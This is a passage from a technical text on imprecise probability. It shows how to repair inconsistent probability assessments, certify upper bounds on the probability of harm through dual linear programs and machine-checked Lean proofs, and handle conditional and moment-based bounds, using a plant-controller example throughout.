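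If nobody can be asked, the modeller can use one of two automatic methods proposed by Walley and his co-authors. Both work on assessments written as lower bounds. Constant reduction subtracts the same amount from every bound, and proportional reduction lowers every bound by the same fraction. With either method, the modeller uses the smallest reduction that removes the contradiction and needs to change only the assessments left on Algorithm 2's final list.

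They illustrate both methods with the football forecaster's ten bounds for the tied patterns. This time they add the assessment that X wins with probability at most 0.5 if either of the two patterns occurs. X's chances in those patterns are at least 0.6 and 0.65, so X's chance given that either occurs must be at least 0.6. The eleven assessments incur uniform loss but not sure loss, since neither pattern is certain to occur. The smallest constant reduction is 0.05, which lowers 0.6 to 0.55 and raises the upper bound of 0.5 to 0.55. The smallest proportional reduction is 1/11, which brings both figures to about 0.545.

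For the plant and its incident log, constant reduction loosens each assessment by about 0.0045 and gives an upper probability of harm of 0.0155. Proportional reduction gives 0.0198. Both figures are below the 0.02 in the log, so neither is a valid upper bound if the log is right. After either repair, the lower probability of harm also equals the upper one, because the repair stops as soon as a single value becomes possible. The result therefore makes the risk look exactly known, even though there was serious disagreement about the plant.

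Quaeghebeur's own method for unconditional assessments avoids this false precision. It finds all the ways of lowering the bounds just enough to make them coherent, and gives each bound its lowest value among them. If one source gives an event a probability of at least 0.6 and another gives it at most 0.5, constant reduction gives exactly 0.55, while Quaeghebeur's method gives a range from 0.5 to 0.6. But its computing time grew roughly exponentially with the number of gambles in tests that went up to ten. He recommends automatic correction only if the people who supplied the assessments have given informed consent and can't help decide on the changes.

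People often contradict themselves when they judge probabilities. *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment* (Osherson, Lane and colleagues) reports that when college students were asked for the chances of simple and complex weather events, none gave coherent answers, although there were coherent probabilities close to what they said. Small slips like these are good candidates for automatic repair. But the same technique can merge the views of people who really disagree, and *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments* (Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari, 2009) extends its correction method to this purpose. A reader can't tell from the repaired numbers whether the repair corrected slips or merged real disagreements. Automatic repair also conceals evidence about the sources. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) cites earlier research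 which found that giving more weight to more coherent judges can make combined estimates more accurate. A modeller who repairs assessments automatically should therefore publish the original ones next to the bound, together with the size of the reduction, which Walley and his co-authors treat as a measure of how inconsistent the assessments were.

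## Certifying the bound with the dual program

Once the assessments are consistent, a solver can compute the upper probability of harm, but a reader who sees only the result has to trust the solver. Every linear program has a dual program, which removes the need for this trust. Each feasible solution of the dual (one that meets all its constraints) proves an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the reader can check the proof using only multiplication and addition.

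### The dual program

The dual has one unknown multiplier λᵢ for each assessment E[gᵢ] ≤ bᵢ, and one further unknown, α:

minimise α + Σ λᵢbᵢ

subject to

α + Σ λᵢgᵢ(ω) ≥ 1_H(ω) for every outcome ω

λᵢ ≥ 0 for every assessment

Here 1_H(ω) is 1 if the outcome ω is in H and 0 if it is not. Troffaes and Hable write the dual of natural extension in this form. α can be negative because it is the multiplier of an equation, the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier of an assessment that states an exact value can be negative for the same reason.

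To see why a feasible solution gives a valid bound, take any distribution P in the credal set and compare expected values under it:

P(H) = E[1_H] ≤ E[α + Σ λᵢgᵢ] = α + Σ λᵢE[gᵢ]

≤ α + Σ λᵢbᵢ

The first line follows from the dual's constraints, since a gamble that is at least as large as another in every outcome has at least as large an expected value. The second follows from the assessments, because the multipliers are nonnegative. Both lines hold for every P in the credal set, so the upper probability of harm is at most α + Σ λᵢbᵢ. This result is called weak duality.

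By strong duality, if the credal set is not empty, the smallest value of the dual equals the upper probability, so a sharp bound always has a proof of this kind. Dvorak and Kolmogorov (2024), in *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions*, illustrate the theorem with the cheapest lunch of rice and lentils that supplies 30 grams of protein and 700 kilocalories, which costs about 0.714 euros. The dual solution prices a gram of protein at 0.01416 euros and a kilocalorie at 0.0004136 euros. At these prices, the nutrients in either food are worth no more than the food costs, so any sufficient lunch must cost at least 30 × 0.01416 + 700 × 0.0004136 ≈ 0.714 euros. Finding the cheapest lunch is a minimisation problem, so its dual proves a lower bound, whereas the dual for the upper probability proves an upper bound.

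### The certificate for the plant

For the plant controller, α = 0 and multipliers of 0.1 for faulty commands, 0.9 for outages and 1 for harm with the monitor up give

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0 = 0.011.

The table shows whether the dual's constraint holds at each of the six outcomes. The total must be at least 1 for outcomes with harm and at least 0 for the others.

| Outcome | Faulty commands (× 0.1) | Outages (× 0.9) | Harm with monitor up (× 1) | Total | Required |
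|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty command, monitor down, harm | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty command, monitor down, no harm | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty command, monitor up, harm | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty command, monitor up, no harm | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound command, monitor down | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sound command, monitor up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Solvers usually report the multipliers along with the answer, but in a small case the worst-case distribution is enough to find them. If the bound is sharp, both inequalities in the proof of weak duality must hold with equality under that distribution. The total must therefore equal the requirement in every outcome with positive probability under that distribution. For the plant, those outcomes are the first, third, fourth and sixth rows of the table. The sixth row gives α = 0. The fourth makes the fault multiplier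 a tenth of the multiplier for harm with the monitor up, and the third then fixes them at 0.1 and 1. The first then gives an outage multiplier of 0.9.

### Buying cover against harm

In the betting terms of Walley and colleagues, the multipliers are stakes, and someone who stands by the assessment E[g] ≤ b will sell the gamble g for b. Suppose the plant's owner must pay 1 euro if a command leads to harm, and wants to be fully covered. The solution to the dual is the cheapest combination of cash and gambles that pays at least 1 euro whenever harm occurs and never leaves the owner in debt.

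The owner buys a tenth of a ticket that pays 1 euro if the command is faulty, and nine tenths of a ticket that pays 1 euro if there is an outage. A whole fault ticket costs 0.02 euros and a whole outage ticket costs 0.01 euros. The owner also makes a bet, with no upfront cost, that applies only if the command is faulty and the monitor is up. The bet wins 0.9 euros if harm follows and loses 0.1 euros if it does not. If a fault and an outage coincide, the two partial tickets together pay 1 euro. If the monitor is up and a faulty command does no harm, the 0.1 euros from the fault ticket covers the lost bet. The package costs 0.011 euros, so nobody who stands by these prices can consistently give harm a probability above 0.011.

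Such stakes can make money with real bookmakers. Nakharutai applied linear programming to betting odds for the 2016 European Football Championship and found that the odds alone allowed no certain profit, but a free coupon for new customers made one possible. The method also gave the amount to place on each bet.

### Checking without trusting the solver

A checker needs the list of outcomes, the assessments, α and the multipliers. The multipliers can come from a good solver, a faulty one or a guess, and they don't have to be optimal. For example, multipliers of 0.2, 0.8 and 1 also satisfy the constraint in all six outcomes and prove a bound of 0.012. A solver that stops early may therefore still give a usable bound.

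A multiplier of 1 for faulty commands and 0 for everything else proves a bound of 0.02, because harm requires a faulty command. This bound is nearly twice as high, but it doesn't depend on the monitor. An assessment with a multiplier of 0 could be false without affecting the proof, so a modeller who doubts the outage figures may prefer the weaker certificate.

*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) describes VIPR, a file format for proofs that a solver's answer is correct, which is based on the same principle. For a linear program, each proof is a weighted combination of the constraints. If all the numbers in the program are rational, suitable rational weights always exist, so the proof can be exact.

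Any distribution in the credal set gives a lower bound on the upper probability of harm. The worst-case distribution for the plant gives harm a probability of 0.011, so the upper probability is at least that. Together with the multipliers, this distribution proves that 0.011 is sharp. If the bounds from the distribution and the multipliers differ, the true upper probability lies between them. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues, 2026) uses this to let a solver stop early. The solver keeps one feasible solution of each program, checks both exactly and stops once their values are within a tolerance set by the user. For the plant, the certificate for 0.012 and the distribution that attains 0.011 would satisfy a tolerance of 0.001.

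A safety case needs only the multipliers to show that the bound holds, but the distribution also shows that the assessments are consistent. The multipliers cannot show this. For example, no distribution satisfies the plant's three assessments together with the incident log's P(H) ≥ 0.02. Multipliers of 0.2, 1.8 and 2 for the original assessments and 1 for the log nevertheless pass the check in every outcome. They "prove" an upper bound of

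0.004 + 0.018 + 0 − 0.02 = 0.002.

Weak duality still holds here, but only vacuously, because no distribution satisfies the constraints. Larger multipliers would give a negative bound. A complete certificate therefore includes both the multipliers and a distribution that satisfies the constraints.

### Rounding

Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues warn in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima* that solvers sometimes return a poor answer without any sign of failure. Even a good answer may violate a constraint slightly. Suppose a solver returns 0.0999999 instead of 0.1 as the plant's fault multiplier. The dual's value is then 0.010999998, which is not a valid bound because it is just below the true upper probability. The check reveals the problem, because the total falls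 short of the requirement by 0.0000001 in three of the six outcomes.

The repair is to raise α by the largest shortfall. This raises the total by the same amount in every outcome, so all the constraints hold again, and the bound becomes 0.011000098. In general, a modeller can turn any approximate dual solution into a valid bound in three steps:

1. Replace any negative multiplier of an upper-limit assessment with 0.
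2. Find the largest shortfall s, which is the greatest value of 1_H(ω) − α − Σ λᵢgᵢ(ω) over all outcomes, or 0 if that is negative.
3. Report α + s + Σ λᵢbᵢ.

This is a special case of a method for linear programs in general that Neumaier and Shcherbina proposed in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (2004). They multiply each shortfall by an upper limit on the corresponding unknown and add up the results. With a limit of 1 on every probability, their formula would add up the shortfalls of all the outcomes. Because the probabilities sum to 1, adding the largest shortfall to the bound is enough. In a model with a million outcomes, each short by a billionth, this adds a billionth to the bound, whereas the sum would add 0.001, which may be more than the risk itself.

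The correction also needs protection from rounding errors. Directed rounding provides this by rounding every step towards the safe side, and interval arithmetic does so by carrying a lower and an upper limit for every number. Jansson's *Rigorous lower and upper bounds in linear programming* (2004) also covers programs whose data are known only within certain ranges. Keil and Jansson tested this method on 87 practical problems, including oil refining and airline scheduling, in *Computational Experience with Rigorous Error Bounds for the Netlib Linear Programming Library* (2006). For minimisation problems like these, the dual gives a lower bound, and the method found a rigorous one for 76 of them, often in a fraction of the time needed to solve the problem. The method can fail when some unknowns have no finite limits, but this doesn't arise when the unknowns are probabilities, which lie between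 0 and 1.

The check must use the assessments as people stated them, not the solver's rounded copy, because rounding can change the bound substantially. In an example from Troffaes and Hable with four outcomes, one gamble takes the values 1, 2/3, 0 and 2 and has an expected value of at most 1/2. Another takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 0 and has an expected value of at most 3/2. The upper expected value of a third gamble, which takes the values 0, 2, 2 and 0, is 2, but it drops to 1 if the coefficient 2/3 becomes even slightly larger.

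Suppose someone types 0.667 for 2/3. A solver can then return the answer 1 with α = −4,000 and multipliers of 4,000 and 1,334, which satisfy every constraint of the mistyped program. With the exact coefficient, the total in the second outcome is only 2/3 instead of the required 2. Raising α by the shortfall of 4/3 gives a bound of 7/3, which is valid but higher than necessary. Large multipliers are a warning sign because they magnify errors in the gambles, in this case by a factor of 4,000 for the first gamble.

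Errors in the checking method can also go unnoticed for years. Guilbeau and colleagues found sign errors in two formulas in Neumaier and Shcherbina's paper, which more than thirty later works had cited without reporting the mistake. They discovered them when their optimisation software produced contradictory results. In one small test, the true minimum was −18,000, but the printed formula gave a supposedly rigorous lower bound of about −3,023. The corrected formula gave −18,963. Software packages differ in the signs they attach to dual solutions, which is one source of confusion. Testing the constraint at every outcome, as in the plant's table, protects against this because multipliers with the wrong signs will usually fail the test.

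### Exact arithmetic

Computing with fractions avoids rounding altogether. Every floating-point number is a fraction, so a short script can convert a solver's multipliers, find the largest shortfall exactly and report a valid bound. To recover the sharp value as well, the script can replace each multiplier with a nearby fraction that has a small denominator. This turns 0.0999999 back into 1/10, and the plant's bound becomes exactly 11/1000. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) describes this technique and a more reliable one, which uses the floating-point solver only to identify which constraints hold with equality and then solves those equations in fractions. Calculating the plant's multipliers from the worst-case distribution worked the same way.

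Solving the whole program in fractions is slower, because their numerators and denominators can grow very long. Exact solvers therefore do most of their calculations in floating-point arithmetic. Casablanca and colleagues describe two strategies. QSopt_ex increases the number of digits until its candidate solution passes an exact check. SoPlex repeatedly corrects the remaining error in an approximate solution, which is usually faster but can fail on numerically difficult problems. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* instead describes repairing an approximate dual solution until it is exactly feasible, and reports that this is faster than solving a series of programs exactly. Such a repair generally involves adjusting many multipliers at once, but it is easier for a harm bound because α appears in every constraint.

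Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent programming errors. *NeuralCert* (2026), which computes bounds for error-correcting codes, rounds a floating-point dual solution to fractions and repairs it in a similar way. An early version used a matrix misaligned by one column and produced 32.0000887 instead of 32. The developers had compared results with published values without noticing the fault, and found it only by testing properties that the matrices should have had.

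### Machine-checked certificates

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used examples. The plant's certificate is short enough to give in full in Lean:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (x1 x2 x3 x4 x5 : ℝ) (h2 : 0 ≤ x2) (h5 : 0 ≤ x5)
    (faulty  : x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≤ 2/100)
    (outage  : x1 + x2 + x5 ≤ 1/100)
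    (monitor : 9/10 * x3 - 1/10 * x4 ≤ 0) :
    x1 + x3 ≤ 11/1000 := by
  linear_combination
    1/10 * faulty + 9/10 * outage + monitor + h2 + 9/10 * h5
```

The last line contains the three multipliers. The terms with h2 and h5 account for the second and fifth outcomes, where the total in the table exceeds the requirement by 1 and 0.9 respectively. The sixth unknown does not appear because α is 0.

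If someone changed 11/1000 to 10/1000, Lean would reject the proof. *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026), which checks larger certificates from another branch of mathematics, explains that a bad certificate cannot produce a false theorem because the command that reads it only proposes a proof, which Lean's kernel, its core proof checker, then verifies. For heavy calculations, Lean can run compiled code instead of the kernel. *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (2026) uses both and notes that a theorem proved with compiled code also depends on Lean's compiler being correct.

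A program can write such proofs. *Lean-PEP* (2026) applies multiplier certificates to bounds on the performance of optimisation algorithms. Each new numerical result comes with its own multipliers, and a program uses them to generate a Lean proof, which Lean then checks. The same approach would suit harm bounds that a modeller has to recompute whenever an assessment changes.

Others have verified the software itself. Parsert (2024), in *Linear Programming in Isabelle/HOL*, uses weak duality to prove a linear programming solver correct, and Isabelle can export the verified solver as a standalone program. Wood, Zhou and Wu (2023), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, translate VIPR certificates into logical formulas that general-purpose solvers can check, and formally prove the translation correct. The underlying theory has been formally verified too. Dvorak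 and Kolmogorov proved strong duality in Lean, and *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) lists earlier proofs in Isabelle and Rocq, though checking a single certificate requires only weak duality, which has a two-line proof.

For a model as small as the plant's, a proof assistant adds little to a check by hand. It becomes more useful when the model has thousands of outcomes, or when the people relying on the bound don't trust those who computed it.

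### From the program to the plant

Even a perfect check applies only to the linear program that the checker receives. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) notes that a programming error can make the problem in a certificate file differ from the intended one, and it uses a second checker, written in Coq, to verify the input. In the plant model, a similar mismatch could come from a mistranslated assessment or a missing outcome, such as harm after a sound command. With the monitor up, the required total for that outcome is 1 but the actual total is 0, so the certificate is invalid. The checker detects this only if the outcome is on its list.

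The assessments are hypotheses in the Lean proof, so Lean does not check whether they are true. If the monitor is actually down for 3% of commands instead of at most 1%, every line of the certificate still passes, even though up to 2% of commands could lead to harm. Maintenance records could reveal the mistake.

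## Bounding harm given that something has been observed

The plant's bound of 0.011 applies to a command about which nothing else is known. If an operator has just learned that a command is faulty, the relevant figure is the probability of harm given a fault. Under any single distribution with P(F) > 0, this is a ratio:

P(H | F) = P(H and F) / P(F)

The upper probability of harm given an observation is the highest value, over the credal set, of the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the observation. Both probabilities can vary across the set, and the ratio can still vary when one of them is known exactly. In an example from Walley and colleagues, two events occur together with a probability of exactly 0.3, and the first has a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probability of the second given the first can then range from 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

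### Rescaling the program

Suppose first that the plant's engineers know the fault rate exactly, so that P(F) = 0.02. The denominator is then constant. The worst-case distribution for the original program already has this fault rate, and harm requires a fault, so the upper probability of harm given a fault is 0.011/0.02 = 0.55.

If P(F) can vary, the ratio is no longer linear in the unknowns, but rescaling makes it so. Divide every unknown by P(F), writing yᵢ for xᵢ/P(F) and t for 1/P(F). With the exact fault rate, the program becomes:

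maximise y₁ + y₃

subject to

y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ = 1

y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ + y₅ + y₆ = t

y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ = 0.02t

y₁ + y₂ + y₅ ≤ 0.01t

0.9y₃ − 0.1y₄ ≤ 0, with no unknown negative

The first constraint sets the rescaled probability of a fault to 1, so the ratio becomes y₁ + y₃. Only constants multiply the new unknown t, so the program is linear. This step is the Charnes–Cooper transformation, which Cozman applies to conditional bounds in general. It requires P(F) to be positive, which is guaranteed when the assessments keep P(F) above some positive number.

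Here the first and third constraints give t = 50. At most half of all faulty commands can then occur during outages, and a tenth of the rest can cause harm, so the upper bound on the probability of harm is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Dividing the solution by 50 recovers the worst-case distribution.

A modeller whose software computes only unconditional bounds can find the same number by trying different values of ν. If F has a positive lower probability, the bound is the only ν for which a gamble worth H − ν after a fault, and 0 otherwise, has an upper expected value of 0. For ν = 0.55, the expected value under the worst-case distribution is 0.011 × 0.45 − 0.009 × 0.55 = 0.

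### Why the bound jumps to 1

The engineers originally assessed only that P(F) is at most 0.02. The third constraint then becomes an inequality, and t can be any number that is at least 50. At t = 100, one command in a hundred is faulty, every faulty command coincides with an outage, and all of them may cause harm. The upper probability of harm given a fault is therefore 1.

For any exact fault rate p from 0.01 to 0.02, the bound is

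0.1 + 0.009/p.

The upper probability of harm given a fault rises from 0.55 at p = 0.02 to 0.70 at p = 0.015 and 1 at p = 0.01. The limit on outages is a share of all commands, so when faults are rarer, outages can coincide with a larger share of them. The plant as a whole becomes slightly safer, because the upper bound on P(H) falls from 0.011 to 0.010, but each fault may be much more dangerous.

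A cap on the fault rate is therefore a cautious input for bounding P(H), but it doesn't help bound P(H | F). The dual solution for 0.55 confirms this. Its multipliers are 0.9 for outages, 1 for harm with the monitor up, 0.45 for P(F) ≥ 0.02, and 0 for P(F) ≤ 0.02. To get a useful conditional bound, the engineers need evidence that faults are not too rare.

Dividing the upper probability of harm by the *lower* probability of a fault gives a valid upper bound on the probability of harm given a fault, but the bound can be loose. If the fault rate is between 0.015 and 0.02, the quotient is about 0.73, while the sharp bound is 0.70. Dividing by the upper probability of a fault instead gives 0.55, which is too low, because this calculation ignores the lower limit on the fault rate.

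### Conditioning events that may have probability zero

The original plant assessments also allow P(F) = 0, where the ratio is undefined. This is common, because an assessment of P(A | B) doesn't constrain P(B). It can happen even in a model with many exact probabilities. In the football tournament described earlier, the forecaster gives all 27 patterns of results a positive probability, but the event that X scores more goals than either rival may still have probability zero, because each pattern could occur without it. An event with a lower probability of zero can still occur, so somebody may well observe it and need a bound.

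Cozman describes two ways to treat the distributions with P(B) = 0. The first is to discard them and take the highest ratio among the others. The second, which goes back to de Finetti, is to keep them and treat conditional probability as a basic notion that must satisfy P(A and B) = P(A | B)P(B). If P(B) = 0, this equation holds for any value of P(A | B), so only the other consistency requirements restrict P(A | B). Natural extension follows the second approach.

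The two approaches can give very different bounds. Suppose the only assessment for the plant is that harm has probability 0. Every distribution with P(F) > 0 then gives P(H | F) = 0, so the first approach gives an upper bound of 0, while natural extension gives 1. Natural extension is safer for bounding harm because a stated probability of 0 often means only that nobody has seen the event yet. If the true probability of harm were one in a billion, faults could be equally rare and always harmful.

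### The margin ε

To define natural extension in these cases, Walley and colleagues loosen every assessment by a small margin ε. They work with lower probabilities, but the identity upper P(H | B) = 1 − lower P(not H | B) converts their results. As in the consistency check, write each assessment as a lower bound on P(Aᵢ | Bᵢ), with Gᵢ as the corresponding bet. The upper probability of H given B is the greatest lower limit of the numbers ν for which some ε > 0 and some weights λᵢ ≥ 0 satisfy

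Σ λᵢ(Gᵢ + εBᵢ) ≤ B(ν − H) in every outcome.

The right-hand side is the profit from selling, at price ν, a ticket that pays 1 if harm occurs, with the sale cancelled if B does not occur. The inequality means this sale is at least as good as a combination of bets that the assessments already support.

When the only assessment is P(H) = 0, the bet is G = −H, and its conditioning event is certain. For a sound command, the inequality becomes λε ≤ 0, so λ must be 0. With λ = 0, the inequality for a harmful command becomes 0 ≤ ν − 1, so ν is at least 1. If ε were exactly 0, the inequality for a sound command would not restrict λ, and λ = 1 would allow ν = 0.

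Since ε multiplies the weights, finding the best ε and the best weights together is not a linear program. Algorithm 3 avoids the difficulty by fixing a very small ε, chosen as in the consistency check, and minimising ν in a single linear program. Write ν(ε) for the result. A larger margin can only raise it, so if the assessments avoid uniform loss,

ν(0) ≤ upper P(H | B) ≤ ν(ε).

An answer computed with ε > 0 is therefore a valid upper bound on harm, apart from rounding, but one computed with ε = 0 may be too low. The difference is negligible for the plant with P(F) = 0.02, where ε = 10⁻⁸ gives 0.55000068.

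Walley and colleagues give a three-outcome example in which the difference is as large as possible. Event A is part of event B, and the only assessment is that if A does not occur, B certainly does not. Setting ε = 0 gives a lower probability of 1 for A given B, but the correct value is 0 because the assessment gives no information about that probability. If the harm is the part of B outside A, the program with ε = 0 gives it an upper probability of 0 given B, when the correct value is 1.

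The same error occurs in a less obvious form in their example with five events and six exact probabilities. Two of these probabilities, 0.6 for A₁ and 0.4 for "not A₁, or A₂", imply that A₁ and A₂ never occur together. The conditioning event is that both occur or neither does, and its lower probability is 0. The table converts their results to upper probabilities.

| ε | Both occur | Both occur, given both or neither |
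|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10⁻² | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.002 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.00002 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000002 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000002 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the margin shrinks, the unconditional bound falls smoothly to its correct value of 0. The conditional bound correctly stays at 1 for any positive margin, because both events can then occur together with a tiny probability while "neither" has probability 0. It drops to 0 only when the margin disappears.

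### When one program is enough

Walley and colleagues prove that, for assessments that avoid uniform loss, setting ε = 0 gives the exact answer if B has a positive lower probability. More generally, it is enough for B to have a positive lower probability given that B or at least one of the conditioning events Bᵢ occurs. Unconditional bounds always meet this condition, which is why the program for P(H) needed no margin.

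The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the answer is also exact if some distribution satisfies the assessments, gives B a positive probability and attains the true bound. The plant with P(F) ≤ 0.02 is an example, since the distribution with one fault in a hundred attains 1. An upper probability of 1 from the program with ε = 0 is always right, because the true value is at least the program's result and at most 1.

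If the assessments force B to have probability zero, the rescaled program has no solution. In the dual form, ν is then unbounded below, and software may report minus infinity as the upper probability of harm. The natural extension can still be 1, for example when the only assessment is P(B) = 0 and H is logically unrelated to B.

### The exact algorithms

A small positive ε can also give a misleading result, although the error is on the high side. Walley and colleagues constructed an example with seven nested events and six assessments, most of them stated to two decimal places. Given that either the innermost event occurs or the outermost one does not, the upper probability of the innermost event is 1/16. Algorithm 3 gives almost exactly that value with ε = 10⁻⁹, but it gives 1 with ε = 10⁻⁸.

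Here ε = 0 gives the right answer. The six assessments imply that the outermost event fails with probability at least 0.00000016, so the conditioning event has a positive lower probability. A margin of 10⁻⁸ in each assessment is enough to remove that minimum.

Algorithm 4 gives the exact answer in every case by finding out which assessments can affect the result:

1. Run the rounds of Algorithm 2, which remove every assessment whose τᵢ is 0, but require the inequality to hold only in outcomes where B does not occur. Stop when a round removes nothing or no assessments are left.
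2. Using only the remaining assessments, solve the program for ν with ε = 0.

The first step keeps an assessment exactly when B has a positive lower probability given that B or the assessment's own conditioning event occurs.

For the plant with P(F) ≤ 0.02, the algorithm removes the limits on faults and outages in the first round. Both bets gain in the outcome with a sound command and a working monitor, so nothing can offset a positive τ for either of them. The only remaining assessment, about harm with the monitor up, doesn't limit harm during an outage, so the bound is 1. If P(F) is exactly 0.02, the lower limit on faults adds a bet that loses 0.02 on every sound command. A large enough weight on that bet offsets all the τᵢ, so the algorithm keeps every assessment and returns 0.55.

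Algorithm 5 is a shortcut that begins with Algorithm 3 and keeps every assessment that receives a positive weight there, so the rounds have to test only the others. In almost all practical problems, none of the others is kept.

The improb library uses Algorithm 4 for its conditional bounds. With the plant model entered earlier, the following lines compute the bound before and after the engineers add a lower limit on the fault rate:

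```python
faulty = set([0, 1, 2, 3])
print(plant.get_upper([1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0], event=faulty))
plant.set_lower([1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0], '0.02')
print(plant.get_upper([1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0], event=faulty))
```

The results are 1 and 11/20. The library's documentation includes a version of the Monty Hall problem that makes a good test for other software. A prize is equally likely to be behind each of three doors. A contestant picks the first, and the host opens another door that hides no prize. Nobody knows which door the host prefers when neither of the other two hides the prize. Given that the host opens the second door, the probability that the prize is behind the first is between 0 and 1/2, so switching to the third wins with probability at least 1/2.

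### A single sequence of pivots

Cozman objects to both kinds of algorithm. Solving a series of linear programs wastes time setting up each one, and a tiny ε requires high numerical precision. When he ran the program for the five-event example through a textbook simplex routine in 64-bit arithmetic, the routine wrongly reported an unbounded solution.

His alternative solves the program once with ε = 0 and then checks the outcomes outside B. It flags an outcome if the two sides of the inequality are equal there while a bet with a positive weight is in force, because any positive margin would then break the inequality. If no outcome is flagged, the answer is exact. Otherwise, the method checks whether other weights would leave room for a margin at the flagged outcome. If none would, it sets the responsible weights to 0 and minimises ν again. The method does all this in one simplex table using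 pivots, the elementary steps of the simplex method.

When the only assessment is P(H) = 0, the method flags the sound command, finds no weight that leaves room, removes the assessment and returns 1. But a flag does not prove that the first answer was wrong. With P(F) = 0.02, the multipliers for 0.55 produce a flag at the outcome with a sound command and a working monitor, where the bets add up to 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.45 × 0.02 = 0. The lower probability of B is 0.02 here, although Cozman states that a flag implies it is zero. The second check clears the flag because other weights leave room, so the method still returns 0.55.

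This approach should save work when conditioning events usually have positive probability, but Cozman left the comparison of running times to future research. Quaeghebeur's *A Propositional CONEstrip Algorithm* describes a later exact method that also discards irrelevant parts of the problem in stages and does not need a small ε.

### A practical rule

For most models, a modeller can avoid the exact algorithms by solving two programs:

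1. Check that the assessments avoid uniform loss.
2. Compute the bound with ε = 0 and again with a small ε such as 10⁻⁸.
3. If the two results agree to the accuracy needed, report the one with ε > 0. The true value lies between them.
4. If they differ, compute the lower probability of B and try a smaller ε. If the gap remains, use Algorithm 4 in exact arithmetic.

The higher figure is the one to use for harm until the modeller has explained a gap. Even an exact algorithm may not justify using the lower one. In the example with seven nested events, the exact answer of 1/16 depends on an upper limit of 0.51 for the second-largest event. If that limit were 0.5100001, the exact answer would be 1. Someone who estimated the limit to two decimal places therefore has no grounds for relying on 1/16.

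A small change in the assessments can move a conditional bound from 0 to 1, even when every linear program is solved correctly. If the plant's engineers state that harm has probability 0 and that at least one command in a million is faulty, the upper probability of harm given a fault is 0. Without the second statement, it is 1. *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods* (Cattaneo, 2013) contrasts unconditional natural extension, whose robustness Troffaes and Hable studied, with updating on new observations, which is generally not robust. Cattaneo later proposed a continuous updating rule, but changing the rule also changes what the bound describes. For a harm bound, better evidence about how often the observed event B occurs is usually more useful.

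## Using bounds on means and variances

Some harms occur when a quantity, such as a temperature or a financial loss, reaches a threshold. Suppose the plant's owner records the loss L from each month's incidents, in thousands of euros, and counts a loss of 10 or more as harm. The owner knows that L averages 1 but not how it is distributed. The outcomes are now the possible values of L, which can be any number from 0 upwards, so no list can contain them all.

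The program still has one unknown for each outcome and one row for each assessment:

maximise P(L ≥ 10)

subject to E[L] = 1 and a total probability of 1, with no probability negative

This linear program has infinitely many unknowns but only two rows. Its dual has two multipliers and infinitely many constraints, one for each value of L. Such programs are called semi-infinite, a term that López and Still (2005) date to 1962 in *Semi-Infinite Programming*.

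Some worst-case distribution uses no more points than the program has rows. If a distribution uses more, we can shift probability among its points without changing any row's total. Shifting in at least one of the two opposite directions doesn't lower the probability of harm, and we can continue until one of the points has probability 0. Repeating this removes the surplus points. When only the mean is constrained, two points are enough.

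### Markov's inequality

The dual asks for a straight line α + λx that is at least 0 for every x ≥ 0 and at least 1 for every x ≥ 10. Among such lines, it seeks the one with the smallest expected value, α + λ. The line x/10 meets both conditions, so by weak duality

P(L ≥ 10) ≤ E[L]/10 = 0.1.

This is Markov's inequality. The bound is attained by the distribution with a loss of 10 in one month out of ten and no loss otherwise. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the problem to placing a pound of modelling dough on a seesaw that must balance at the mean. To get as much dough as possible at or beyond the threshold, one puts that dough exactly at the threshold, where it has the least leverage, and the rest at 0, where it has the most leverage on the other side.

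The multiplier of the mean is positive, so the same proof works if the owner knows only that the mean is at most 1.

### Adding the variance

The variance of L equals E[L²] − E[L]², so it depends on the mean and is not the expected value of a fixed gamble. When the mean is exactly 1, a variance of 4 is equivalent to E[L²] = 5, which is an ordinary row in the linear program. Adding this row lets the dual use a quadratic polynomial in L instead of a line.

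A natural candidate is a squared expression that is 0 at some point c and 1 at the threshold:

q(x) = ((x − c)/(10 − c))²

It is never negative, and for c between 0 and 10 it keeps rising beyond 10. Its expected value is (4 + (1 − c)²)/(10 − c)², which is smallest at c = 5/9. This gives q(x) = ((9x − 5)/85)², and

E[q(L)] = (81 × 5 − 90 × 1 + 25)/7225 = 340/7225 = 4/85 ≈ 0.047.

To show that the bound of 4/85 is sharp, take a loss of 10 with probability 4/85 and a loss of 5/9 with probability 81/85. The mean is 40/85 + 45/85 = 1 and the mean square is 400/85 + 25/85 = 5, so this distribution satisfies both assessments and attains the bound.

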